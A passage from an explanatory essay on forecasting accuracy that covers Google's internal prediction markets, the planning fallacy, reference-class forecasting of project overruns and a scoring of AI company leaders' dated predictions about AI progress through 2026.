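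Members of the project being bet on and their friends made about 10 percent of the trades. They were more often on the optimistic side, and they made no systematic profit or loss. These estimates are rough, and the optimism is statistically significant only for the friends. The members' optimism is about the same size, but the estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. A modest profit or loss for the members would also have been hard to detect.

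These employees should have had the best information in the company, and if they had used it well, they would have made money from everybody else. Most likely, their optimism lost them about as much money as their knowledge earned.

Experienced engineers at headquarters, who were close to the work but not on the project, traded less optimistically and more profitably. Programmers earned about 9 percentage points more on their trades than the people they traded with.

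In the first section's model, an insider who expected half the true time had a mean squared error of 0.57. Suppose that insider works on the project, and a colleague outside it has noisier information, with a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 0.3, but a bias of only −0.2. The colleague's mean squared error is 0.5² + 0.2² = 0.29, about half as large. These numbers are invented, but the pattern matches the Uber and NASA cases, where staff outside the group promoting the forecast were more realistic.

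Project members could also have been betting strategically, to make their work look on track. Senior managers read the market prices, which appeared on the home page of Google's internal website. One executive told a company meeting that Google had failed for six quarters to fill a senior post and that the traders had predicted this, joking, "I am shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing at this company". Managers changed the plan, and Google filled the post that quarter. According to the draft, strategy, overconfidence and inexperience all contributed to the optimism.

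A market contains fewer independent opinions than it has traders. Cowgill and colleagues found that Google employees traded like the people who sat near them. If a colleague ten feet away had bet on an outcome, an employee was 12 to 20 percent more likely to take the same side. People on different floors of one building traded no more alike than people in different cities. Google moved its American staff to new desks about every 90 days, so the researchers could test whether like-minded people had chosen to sit together. Employees' bets resembled those of people they had sat near three months before, but not those of people they would sit near three months later, so neighbours were probably influencing one another.

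Neighbours pass on mistakes as well as any real information. If the errors of n forecasters have a correlation of ρ, their average forecast is only as accurate as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.2, the average of a hundred traders is about as accurate as the average of five independent ones.

### Why companies closed the markets

Google and Ford had both discontinued their markets by the time the 2015 paper came out. For that reason, according to Information Transfer Economics (2015), Hanson replied to praise of the paper that whether the markets "worked" depends on what one means by the word.

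Some of these prediction markets closed for ordinary reasons. Hewlett-Packard seems to have stopped running its markets when its collaboration with academics at Caltech ended. Google's market wound down after the employees who founded it left, and in 2020, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, other employees started a new one called Gleangen. Yagudin and colleagues add that the software was clumsy and that it is hard to write questions that are both precise enough to settle and relevant to a decision. A 20 percent improvement in decisions could be worth a lot to a company without anyone noticing it. Yagudin and colleagues are much more confident that companies drop the markets than about why.

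Other markets closed because of what they forecast. Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior managers shut down or limited a market after its traders forecast problems with a project. One of those projects became a well-known debacle, which they could not name. They suggest several motives:

- A chief executive may prefer that nobody has an early, clear measure of a project that is going badly.
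- Managers may already know about the trouble and not want the rest of the staff to know.
- Optimistic employees may work harder or accept lower pay, so a company can lose by correcting them.
- A forecast that an important project will fail could count as inside information, which would restrict employees' share dealing or force the company to tell its shareholders.

Google avoided the last problem by not running markets on the objectives that mattered most to its share price, such as advertising revenue. The evidence therefore leaves out the forecasts that investors would most like to check.

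Employees can now also bet on public prediction markets. In *As prediction markets gain popularity, HR can help dodge risky bets*, Parisi cites reports that staff at Google and the accounting firm KPMG allegedly used inside information to profit on these markets. Such trades can improve a public forecast, but employers have good reason to forbid them.

### Managers against stock analysts

Managers of public companies often publish forecasts of their own annual earnings per share, and outside analysts forecast the same number. Earnings are therefore one of the few subjects on which researchers can compare insiders and outsiders thousands of times. Hutton, Lee and Shu (2012), in *Do Managers Always Know Better?*, found that neither group was more accurate overall.

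Managers forecast earnings more accurately than analysts when they depended on the managers' own decisions, which outsiders find hard to anticipate. This happened at companies with unusually large inventories, unused capacity or a current loss, where managers were choosing whether to cut production, close a plant or sell inventory at a discount. Analysts were more accurate when a company's earnings moved with the wider economy, such as national output or energy costs. The two groups were about equally accurate when earnings followed the industry's, even though analysts usually specialise in an industry.

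A technology's arrival date usually depends on both the company's own progress and decisions made outside it. Waymo's managers could see their cars' faults before anyone outside the company, but they had no comparable advantage in predicting what California's regulators would do.

Managers' earnings forecasts reflect more than private information, because managers can choose when to publish a forecast and then act to meet it, much as the chip industry worked to meet its roadmap. Their disadvantage on questions about the economy also varies. A later study, described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Economic Downturns and the Informativeness of Management Earnings Forecasts* (2021), found that managers' forecasts became more accurate relative to analysts' during downturns. The researchers attribute this to managers' better judgment of how a downturn will affect their own company. Analysts may still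 be better at forecasting the downturn itself.

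## The planning fallacy and forecasting from similar past projects

Google's project members were too optimistic about their own deadlines, perhaps partly to please their managers. But people underestimate how long their own work will take even when they have nobody to please. Kahneman and Tversky called this the planning fallacy in their 1977 report, which a journal published in 1979. They pointed out that scientists and writers make this mistake despite long experience of missing their own schedules, and that people often make it even when they are penalized for it.

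Their explanation starts with the inside view, in which people add up the time for each step of their own plan. A building finishes on time only if no supplier is late, no workers strike and the weather stays normal. As with ITER's parts, the chance of at least one problem can be high even when each is unlikely, and people underestimate how quickly small risks add up. Adding slack seldom fixes the error, because people adjust their first figure too little. Kahneman and Tversky recommended the outside view, in which the forecaster asks how long similar projects usually take instead of trying to guess what will go wrong.

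### Kahneman's textbook

In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman describes a team he assembled in the 1970s to write a high school textbook on judgment and decision making for Israel's education ministry. After about a year of weekly meetings, he asked everyone to write down how long the rest of the work would take. The answers ran from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, about other teams at the same stage. Fox said that about 40 percent of them had never finished, that the rest had taken seven to ten years, and that this team was slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and took another eight years to finish, about four times its forecast. By then the ministry had lost its enthusiasm, and the schools never used the book.

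Fox's guess had been in the same range as everybody else's. He knew the base rate but did not connect it with his forecast until Kahneman asked him about other people's projects. Kahneman says the accuracy of the seven-to-ten-year figure was surely a fluke and is not evidence for the outside view. Fox was working from memory, and this was only one project.

### Students and their deadlines

*Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) provides better evidence from five experiments. In the first, 37 psychology students who were close to finishing an honours thesis predicted when they would hand it in. They also predicted the date if everything went as well as it possibly could, and if everything went as badly as it possibly could.

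| Forecast | Days predicted | Share who finished by then |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes well | 27.4 | 11% |
| Best guess | 33.9 | 30% |
| Everything goes badly | 48.6 | 49% |
| Actual average | 55.5 | – |

On average, the students took 1.6 times as long as their best guesses, and half missed even their worst-case date. The true average delay was longer, because these figures leave out four students who still had not finished two semesters later.

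The students' forecasts were still informative. Those who predicted a later date did finish later, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. Kahneman and Tversky give a formula for what such a correlation is worth. If ρ is the correlation, the forecaster's range of likely outcomes shrinks to √(1 − ρ²) of the range for the whole reference class. For the thesis students that is 0.64. Somebody who corrected for the average delay and then used each student's own forecast would need a range about a third narrower than somebody who knew only how long theses usually take. (The formula assumes normally distributed errors, and these were skewed, so this is a rough figure.)

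The second experiment used everyday tasks such as writing an essay, cleaning an apartment or fixing a bicycle. The slip factor was 1.8 for both academic and other tasks. Buehler and his colleagues told some of the students that they would check the accuracy of the forecasts, but those students were just as optimistic as the rest. Students were on average 74 percent sure of finishing their academic work on time, but only 37 percent did.

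Many of the academic tasks had a deadline set by a teacher. On average, students predicted they would finish in 5.9 days but finished in 11.0, close to the deadline at 12.9 days. Someone who knew only the deadline would probably have made a better forecast than the students did.

To find out why people underestimate how long tasks take, the researchers had students think aloud while making a forecast. About 71 percent of their thoughts were plans for the task, 3 percent were about problems that might come up, and 1 percent were about past problems. Yet students in a separate classroom survey knew their own record, reporting that they had finished about two thirds of their past projects later than expected.

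The last two experiments used a computer assignment that took about an hour and was due in one or two weeks. Before forecasting when they would finish, some students recalled when they had finished similar assignments. Others also had to work out when they would finish this one if they behaved as usual, and describe how that might happen. In the final experiment, other students acted as observers and forecast when a particular student would finish. They used that student's own forecast, along with the student's plans, past record or both.

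| Forecaster | Predicted days | Actual days | Average size of miss, in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student, no prompting | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.8 |
| Student who recalled past assignments | 5.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 |
| Student who recalled them and applied them to this one | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1.9 |
| Observer | 8.5 | 6.8 | 2.7 |

Recalling past experience did not by itself improve the students' predictions. Applying that experience to the task removed the bias, but their errors were just as large because they now guessed too late as often as too early. The students said they usually finished about a day before a deadline, but they finished this assignment several days early. Nearly half of the observers mentioned the student's past record, and they guessed too late, as Rodney Brooks did about robotaxis.

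### Later studies and their limits

Other researchers have found the same bias in many settings. *Is your time always running out?* (Jarrett, 2005) reports that Buehler's group later found teams to be even more optimistic than individuals. This is a problem for project schedules because teams usually write them.

The bias seems to be weaker for work that people repeat often and control themselves. Katt, Tawfik and colleagues (2021), in *The Planning Fallacy in the Orthopedic Operating Room*, asked nine surgeons to forecast the length of 759 operations. The surgeons underestimated the total time in the room by 17.3 percent, but not the time they would spend operating. Surgeons learn within hours whether a forecast of their own work was right, and the rest of the time in the room depends largely on other staff.

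Some forecasts overestimate how long work will take. *What is known about software effort estimation in 2024* (2024) reports that in software companies' records, short tasks tend to take longer than estimated and long tasks less time. *Self-regulation of time* notes that researchers disagree about whether people generally underestimate or overestimate how long tasks take. The planning fallacy is a strong tendency for some kinds of task, so a listener shouldn't assume that every insider's forecast needs the same correction.

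A base rate taken from memory can also be wrong, so written records are a safer source. *Time-on-task estimation for tasks lasting hours spread over multiple days* reports that in 79 percent of cases, programming students overestimated the time they had already spent on an assignment, usually by 45 percent or more.

### Reference-class forecasting

Reference-class forecasting turns the outside view into a routine that needs records instead of memories. Bent Flyvbjerg, the planning researcher who had studied cost overruns in transport projects, developed it from Kahneman and Tversky's work. It has four steps:

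1. Choose a class of finished projects, similar enough to compare with the new one and numerous enough to count.
2. For each past project, find the percentage by which the final cost exceeded the estimate, after removing inflation. Use estimates made at the same stage as the new one.
3. Decide what risk of an overrun is acceptable, and find the overrun that only that share of past projects exceeded. This is the uplift.
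4. Add the uplift to the new estimate.

If F(x) is the share of past projects that overran by x or less, and r is the accepted risk of exceeding the budget, the uplift u satisfies F(u) = 1 − r. The budget is then the estimate times (1 + u). The same method works for dates, with slip factors in place of cost overruns.

In 2004 the UK's Department for Transport published uplifts that Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI had calculated from 172 road projects and 46 rail projects.

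| Accepted risk of an overrun | Uplift for roads | Uplift for rail |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15% | 40% |
| 40% | 24% | 45% |
| 30% | 27% | 51% |
| 20% | 32% | 57% |
| 10% | 45% | 68% |

If planners estimate that a new motorway will cost £100 million and they accept a 20 percent risk of going over budget, they should ask for £132 million. Planners traditionally add a fixed allowance instead, often 10 percent, as the UK government's *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* points out. More than half the projects in this class of roads would have used up a 10 percent allowance.

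### The Edinburgh trams

*From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes the first project to use the method, a planned tram line in Edinburgh called Line 2. The promoters had estimated the cost at £255 million and added a 25 percent allowance, for a total of about £320 million. Reviewers working for the Scottish Parliament applied the rail uplifts, which gave a budget of £357 million for an even chance of staying within it and £400 million for a 20 percent risk of exceeding it. Based on past rail projects, the promoters' total was therefore more likely than not to be too low.

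Nobody can score that forecast, because the city never built Line 2 as planned. It combined part of the route with another line and budgeted £545 million for trams from the airport to Newhaven. The line opened in 2014, about three years late, and stopped in the city centre. IJGlobal gives a best estimate of £835.7 million for this shortened line, 53 percent more than the budget for the whole one. In 2019 the city expected the unbuilt 4.6 kilometres to cost another £207.3 million (Forster 2019, *Flyvbjerg advises Edinburgh on costing tram line extension*). The two amounts add up to 1.9 times the original budget, without adjusting for inflation.

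Adding the 57 percent rail uplift to £545 million would have given £856 million, enough for the shortened line but not for the full route. The comparison is rough because the £545 million probably already included some allowance for risk. Even so, the higher figure would have been a much better estimate than the budget.

For its tram extension, Edinburgh commissioned the *Reference Class Forecast for the York Place to Newhaven Project* from Flyvbjerg's consultancy, Oxford Global Projects. The extension opened in June 2023, reportedly within its £207.3 million budget. This is only weak evidence for the method, because one outcome is not enough to test forecasts given as probabilities. Flyvbjerg also has a commercial interest in the method.

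Broader tests are more encouraging. In 2016 two Belgian researchers, Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke, used records of real projects to compare reference-class forecasting with the usual methods, including simulations like the one NASA used for Orion. Reference-class forecasting was the most accurate for both cost and time.

The results for individuals are weaker. In *Using Our Past to Predict Our Future*, Friesdorf (2020) tried the method on personal projects in four experiments with 1,425 people. It made forecasts less optimistic in three of them. In one experiment, students who did not use the method finished 0.73 days later than they had predicted, while students who used a simple version of it finished almost exactly when they had predicted. The difference could have been due to chance, and a software error lost the forecasts of students who used the full version. Students in that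 experiment recalled finishing past projects slightly earlier than they had predicted, so the reference class they remembered was too favorable. In earlier experiments, people who believed they usually finished late made forecasts as optimistic as everyone else's.

### Overruns with fat tails

Flyvbjerg's database now covers more than 16,000 projects in 136 countries. In *How Big Things Get Done*, a 2023 book with the journalist Dan Gardner, he reports that 47.9 percent of the projects came in on budget or better. Only 8.5 percent met both budget and schedule, and 0.5 percent also delivered the benefits their planners had promised.

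The average overrun varies a great deal between kinds of project, and so does the size of the worst ones.

| Kind of project | Average cost overrun | Share that overran by 50% or more | Average overrun of those projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 1% | 2% | 50% |
| Roads | 16% | 11% | 102% |
| Rail | 39% | 28% | 116% |
| Information technology | 73% | 18% | 447% |
| Nuclear power | 120% | 55% | 204% |
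| Olympic Games | 157% | 76% | 200% |

Among information technology projects, the 18 percent with large overruns contribute 0.18 × 447, or 80 points, to the average overrun of 73 percent. The other 82 percent must therefore have finished about 9 percent under budget on average. A manager whose past few software projects all finished under budget could be right about the typical project and still badly underestimate the risk of a large overrun.

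This is a fat-tailed distribution, in which extreme results are rare but large enough to dominate the average. It is a problem for reference-class forecasting because an uplift shows how often a budget will fail but not by how much. A software project with a 50 percent uplift has only an 18 percent risk of an overrun, but the projects that do go over cost on average 5.5 times the original estimate, or 3.6 times the raised budget.

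In the most extreme cases the average is unreliable. Suppose the chance of an overrun larger than x falls in proportion to x^(−α), which statisticians call a power law. If α is 1 or less, the distribution has no finite average, and the average of the projects seen so far will keep jumping as new extreme overruns arrive, however many projects there are. In 2021 Flyvbjerg and two colleagues concluded that the costs of the Olympics follow a power law of this kind. They had data on only a few dozen Games, so their estimate of α is uncertain, but a host city would still be unwise to treat the worst overrun so far as the worst possible one.

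### Objections to the data

Flyvbjerg's most persistent critics are Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, who study construction. Forster (2018), in *Academics clash on causes of transport cost overruns*, reports their argument that researchers have exaggerated the role of optimism and deception in cost overruns. They also object to how Flyvbjerg chose his data and to the baseline from which he measures overruns.

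Flyvbjerg measures overruns from the estimate that officials had when they decided to build. At that point engineers have often done little of the design, and the project may grow considerably before officials sign a contract. Suppose they approve a road at £100 million, later add a junction and a cycle path, sign a contract for £120 million and finally pay £130 million. The overrun is 30 percent measured from the approval and 8 percent measured from the contract. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui think that much of the overrun measured from approval reflects changes to the project rather than bad forecasting.

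Flyvbjerg and his colleagues replied that the critics themselves mix baselines, remove outliers and rely on unrepresentative samples. The two sides are unlikely to agree about causes, but for forecasting, the cause of an overrun matters less than whether overruns on the past projects and the new one are measured from the same baseline. Officials deciding whether to approve a road need to know how much the cost of approved roads usually grows, including any growth from added junctions, while a contractor bidding for the work needs the smaller figure that excludes such additions.

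Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui have a stronger case on motives, since we can't tell honest error from strategic misrepresentation by looking at average overruns. Cantarelli, in *Kahneman's legacy in project management*, notes that Love and others have also described a pessimism bias, in which planners add too much for risk and inflate their budgets. An uplift could make this worse, because some contractors will probably find ways to spend another 32 percent if they know the client has set it aside.

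### The hiding hand

The economist Albert Hirschman gave a different reason for not correcting optimistic forecasts. In 1967, after studying eleven development projects, he argued that planners underestimate both the difficulties and their own ability to solve them. In his account, a "hiding hand" conceals the difficulties, so planners start projects they would otherwise refuse, and then find solutions. One of his examples was a paper mill in what is now Bangladesh that found other supplies after the surrounding bamboo, its raw material, flowered and died.

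In 2016, Flyvbjerg and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein used data on 2,062 projects to test Hirschman's idea that unexpected benefits make up for unexpected costs. This happened in about one project in five. In the others, planners had usually been too optimistic about both costs and benefits.

That is good evidence against a general rule, but it can't settle how much would be lost by forecasting soberly, because the data include only projects that went ahead. Teller's unjustified confidence in his first hydrogen bomb design kept him working until a better one appeared. Hirschman's argument is also about whether to correct a forecast before deciding. He accepts that the forecasts are wrong, so his argument doesn't help an investor who needs to know when a product will be ready.

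### Choosing a class for something new

The most serious practical difficulty is the first step, choosing a class of similar past projects, because most projects belong to several classes and the forecast depends on the choice. American weapons programmes in the 1970s typically slipped their schedules by a little over 10 percent. Adding that slip to the 71 months in the Orion team's schedule gives a launch in early 2022. The same calculation with NASA missions gave April 2023, still three years before the actual launch.

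Kahneman and Tversky described choosing a comparison class as a trade-off. For a new novel, the class of all novels has plenty of data but is too varied, while the author's earlier books match most closely but are very few. Small classes are especially likely to miss the worst outcomes. With only five past projects, there is a 0.8⁵, or 33 percent, chance that none comes from the worst fifth of the distribution.

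Insiders tend to object that their project is unlike any before it. Cantarelli calls this uniqueness bias and says managers are rarely right that their project is unique. COVID-19 vaccines were an exception, because their developers overlapped the trial phases. An insider who rejects a reference class should be able to name the step that has changed and say how much time the change saves.

### RAND's first-of-a-kind plants

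When nobody has built a particular technology before, a forecaster can still look at how first attempts at other new technologies turned out. The RAND Corporation did this for the US Energy Department, which wanted to know what synthetic fuel plants would actually cost. For *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants*, Merrow, Phillips and Myers (1981) persuaded 34 companies to share confidential records on 44 chemical, oil and mineral plants, most of them using new technology. These records let outsiders build a base rate from insiders' private information.

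They compared the estimates that companies made at five stages with the final cost.

| Stage of the estimate | Accuracy that estimators expected | Average estimate, as a share of final cost | Typical range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, during research | within 40% | 49% | 27–72% |
| 1 | within 30% | 62% | 40–85% |
| 2 | within 20% | 78% | 63–92% |
| 3 | within 10% | 83% | 71–95% |
| 4, engineering complete | within 5% | 93% | 85–101% |

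The first estimates averaged about half the final cost. Estimators expected to be too high as often as too low, but nearly all their errors were underestimates until the design was almost finished. Final costs typically ranged from 1.4 to 3.7 times the first estimate, so doubling every early figure would remove most of the bias but leave a large uncertainty.

These figures also matter to the dispute about baselines, because large overruns remained after RAND removed inflation, changes in the plant's capacity or products, and outside events such as strikes, bad weather and new regulations. Merrow and colleagues traced most of the variation to how far the technology departed from earlier plants, how well the company had defined the project and its site, and how complex the plant was.

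RAND measured newness with facts that companies had early on, such as how many steps in the process nobody had run at commercial scale and what share of the investment went into them. A forecaster can therefore do better than applying one average to every new plant, and Horvath's *Pioneer Plants Study User's Manual*, which RAND published in 1983, explains how. The companies' usual estimating methods gave these facts too little weight.

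More than half the plants also missed their production goals in the second six months after start-up, even though companies routinely assumed high output when they calculated whether a plant would be profitable. The announced opening date of a new kind of plant is therefore a poor guide to when it will run at full capacity.

Companies chose whether to take part, RAND dropped 14 of 58 projects for missing data, and the study covers only completed plants. It leaves out pioneer plants that companies abandoned halfway, which would have had the worst overruns, so the averages probably slightly understate overruns on first-of-a-kind projects.

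## AI company forecasts that have come due

Unlike the owners of RAND's pioneer plants, AI companies have not opened their planning files to researchers. But their leaders often make public forecasts with dates, and several of those dates have passed.

The table scores six forecasts by the same rule. The forecast time runs from the statement to the latest date the speaker gave, which favors speakers who gave a range. The actual time runs from the statement to the first dated evidence that the predicted event had happened or, if there is none, to the start of December 2026.

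| Made | By | Forecast | Latest date given | Outcome | Slip factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | Elon Musk | AI vastly smarter than humans | July 2025 | Not on a strict reading | at least 1.3 |
| April 2024 | Elon Musk | AI smarter than the smartest human | April 2026 | Not on a strict reading | at least 1.3 |
| January 2025 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | Agents join the workforce and change what companies produce | December 2025 | About June 2026 at OpenAI | 1.4 |
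| March 2025 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Roughly January to May 2026 at Anthropic | 1.8–2.3 |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | Automated research intern | September 2026 | 6 September 2026, by its own definition | 0.9 |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Internal method for breaking its safeguards that matches its bug bounty | 1 January 2027 | October 2026, by its own assessment | 0.7 |

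Companies met two goals early and missed four forecasts, which is too few cases to average. The forecasting company judged the result itself only in the two successful cases.

### Ninety percent of the code

In an interview at the Council on Foreign Relations on 10 March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he thought AI would be writing 90 percent of the code "in three to six months". He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI wrote essentially all of it (transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025).

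He didn't say whose code he meant. If he meant everyone's, he was badly wrong. After six months, The Information asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to grade the forecast, and Claude gave it an F. Claude estimated from industry surveys that AI wrote about 40 percent of all code and 20 to 25 percent of the code that reached finished products.

The kinder reading is that he meant code at Anthropic. About seven months after the forecast, the AI safety group Redwood Research checked that version in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*. The author, who had talked to Anthropic employees, believed that AI wrote about 90 percent of merged code (code added to the company's shared codebase) on a minority of teams, and about half across the company. The company-wide share was probably closer to 90 percent if single-use scripts are counted.

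By then Amodei had said in one interview that "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code came from Claude, and in another that his prediction was "absolutely true" within the company. When the second interviewer pressed him, he changed this to "on many teams". So he was vague even about a current figure that his own staff could count. Redwood Research reads "three to six months" as roughly a 65 percent chance by month six, which gives his forecast a Brier score of 0.85, worse than the 0.5 that a 50 percent forecast would get.

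Later figures from inside the company still differ. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding tool, said that "pretty much 100%" of the company's code was AI-generated (Fortune, 2026). Four months later the company's measured figure for merged code was "more than 80%" (Anthropic, *When AI builds itself*). According to a footnote, the higher estimates include scripts and experiments, while the lower one misses some of Claude's work and counts machine-generated filler as not written by Claude. The true share of merged code therefore may or may not have passed 90 percent by May.

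Even so, Claude wrote only a low single-digit percentage of that code before February 2025. The enormous change Amodei forecast took about twice as long as he said it would. Daring Fireball had saved the forecast for a year, expecting to laugh at it, but its post *Claim Chowder* (2026) concludes that Amodei was wrong only in being too facile.

The forecast also concerned a proxy for how much faster the work goes, as miles per disengagement was a proxy for robotaxis. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. The median guess among 130 research staff was that AI let them produce four times as much. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI systems, notes that AI-written code may be wordier, or may be code that nobody would have bothered to write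 before. It also cites Anthropic's statement that AI had sped up the company's overall research and development by "well short of" a factor of two.

### Agents, an intern and AGI

In a January 2025 blog post, Sam Altman wrote that the year might bring the first AI agents to "join the workforce" and materially change the output of companies. (An agent is an AI program that carries out a multi-step task by itself.) Agents arrived in 2025, but the change in output came later, even at Altman's company, OpenAI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its median researcher used coding agents only modestly at the start of 2026, and that the agents' total running time passed the research staff's working hours only in June. By mid-August, agents were running for 3.1 workdays for each human workday. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports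 a ratio of 6 to 1 at Anthropic that month.

Hours are only one possible measure of a "material" change. Code per engineer at Anthropic began to rise during 2025, so a lenient judge could say Altman's forecast came true on time.

The Information reports that in October 2025 OpenAI set a goal of building an automated research intern. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached the goal "according to our measurements". It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Because OpenAI set the target, wrote the definition and took the measurements, it had some freedom to decide what counted as finished, as the leaders of the genome project did.

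The same announcement includes evidence that a stricter judge could count against the claim. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. Over the previous six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. These interventions don't refute the claim, because human interns need help too. Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, told The Information that he would already choose the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human intern for most tasks.

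Musk's dates are for artificial general intelligence (AGI), and his definitions are the loosest of all. In 2020 he told *The New York Times* that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years. In April 2024 he said that AI smarter than the smartest human would probably come the next year, or within two years. The table uses a strict reading, in which one system has to beat every person at all kinds of thinking. That had not happened by September 2026, when people at OpenAI still set the research priorities and judged which results to pursue. On a looser reading, in which AI only has to beat every person at some kind of thinking, computers had already done so at chess in the 1990s.

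### Forecasts that are not yet due

| Made | By | Forecast | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Anthropic | "Powerful AI" | Early 2027 |
| March 2025 | Amodei | Models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in many fields, able to do any remote work | March 2027 to March 2029 |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 |
| Mid-2026 | Anthropic | AI could do tasks that take a person weeks | 2027 |
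| August 2026 | 91% of surveyed Anthropic staff | AI capable of a Nobel-level discovery | 2030 |

Amodei attached "maybe 70 or 80 percent confidence" to the second forecast, so it is the easiest to score. At 75 percent, his Brier score will be 0.13 if the forecast comes true by March 2029 and 1.13 if it doesn't. The first forecast's date is only months away. In 2025, Redwood Research worried that Anthropic would be slow to admit it if that date started to look wrong.

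The fourth forecast extends a measured trend. METR estimates the length of software task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. Anthropic cites about four minutes for its best model in March 2024, an hour and a half in March 2025 and 12 hours in March 2026, and says the length now doubles roughly every four months. At that pace, it would reach about 57 hours, or seven working days, by the end of 2026 and about 11 working weeks by the end of 2027. But the trend can't be checked for long without longer tasks. METR was already running out of them when it tested one model released in 2026, and could say only that the model managed "at least" 16 hours.

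### How outsiders did

Outsiders' similar forecasts have mostly been too low. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked 421 people around the start of 2025 to forecast results for the end of that year. They were mostly juniors in the field, recruited through social media and a newsletter, so few can have seen unreleased models. Epoch AI, a research institute, analysed the answers. The table's last column gives the median forecaster's expected improvement as a share of the actual improvement.

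| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Expected share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 96% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 177% |

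Two of the five forecasts were almost exact. The Cybench forecast was wrong partly because some forecasters judged by how hard the tasks looked instead of extending the trend in scores, and partly because others expected companies to hide good results on hacking tests.

The forecasters did worse outside the benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined revenue of $16 billion a year, but the figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given the forecasters an outdated starting point of $4.7 billion, when the true one was about $6.4 billion. Many assumed revenue would double or triple, the usual yearly growth, but it grew 4.8-fold. Tripling the correct starting point would have given only $19.2 billion. The forecasters also expected 2 percent of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's biggest problem, but about 0.6 percent did.

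Forecasters also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60 percent for hacking, 65 percent for acting autonomously and 30 percent for chemical, biological and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score is 0.52, about the same as forecasting 50 percent every time, though three questions are too few to show much.

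Professional forecasters and recognised experts have also underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a late-2025 survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and others that included questions about a hard programming benchmark. The median expert expected the best score to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent within weeks of the survey closing. A reader pointed out that this was 5 problems out of 15, which gives a standard error of about 12 percentage points, but the 2030 forecast was still clearly much too low. In an earlier study by the institute, both subject experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) underestimated progress on three other benchmarks.

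### Insiders whom progress surprised

Buck Shlegeris, in *How useful is the information you get*, recalls that ChatGPT's popularity seems to have surprised even the people who had worked on it. The quality of DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, also seems to have surprised staff at American AI companies.

Amodei said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2026 that the technology had advanced about as he had expected three years earlier, with "plus or minus a year or two here and there", but that he might not have predicted the particular direction of code. An error of two years either way on a three-year forecast gives slip factors from 0.3 to 1.7. He was also judging his forecast from memory, which is weaker evidence than his dated statement about code.

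### Two and a half months of foresight

In May 2026, Shlegeris, who works at Redwood Research, tried to quantify insiders' information advantage. He imagined choosing between a job at a leading AI company, with access to its private information, and a crystal ball that shows him what he would know as an outsider some months from now. For learning things that help AI go well, he guessed that he would be indifferent between the two if the crystal ball showed him 2.5 months ahead. The median answer from the company staff he asked was similar.

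He considers three kinds of private information:

- Safety work is where he thinks insiders know most, especially how companies train a model's character and how managers react to signs of trouble.
- Knowledge of unreleased models used to be worth more. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept its first reasoning model secret for about ten. Competition now pushes companies to release models soon after testing them.
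- Secret algorithms matter least, in his view, since models that anyone can download are not far behind. There were exceptions. OpenAI and Anthropic knew a better rule for balancing a model's size against its training data before DeepMind published it, and the rule would have helped outsiders predict progress.

Shlegeris is not very sure of the total and would like someone to run a proper survey. He hears a lot of industry gossip, so the gap is probably wider for an ordinary reader. Insiders also see only their own company. The gap could grow quickly if one company pulled far ahead, because it would have less reason to release its best models and because more progress would happen in two months.

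He was not estimating how much inside access improves a dated forecast, but a rough calculation is possible. Suppose errors build up like Farmer and Lafond's random walk, so that the typical error grows with the square root of the time ahead. Seeing 2.5 months further then cuts the error of a six-month forecast by 24 percent and the error of a two-year forecast by only 5 percent. If that is about right, an AI executive's private information should help a good deal with this winter's model and hardly at all with 2028. (Amodei had that advantage for his code forecast and still missed.)

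### What Anthropic's staff expect

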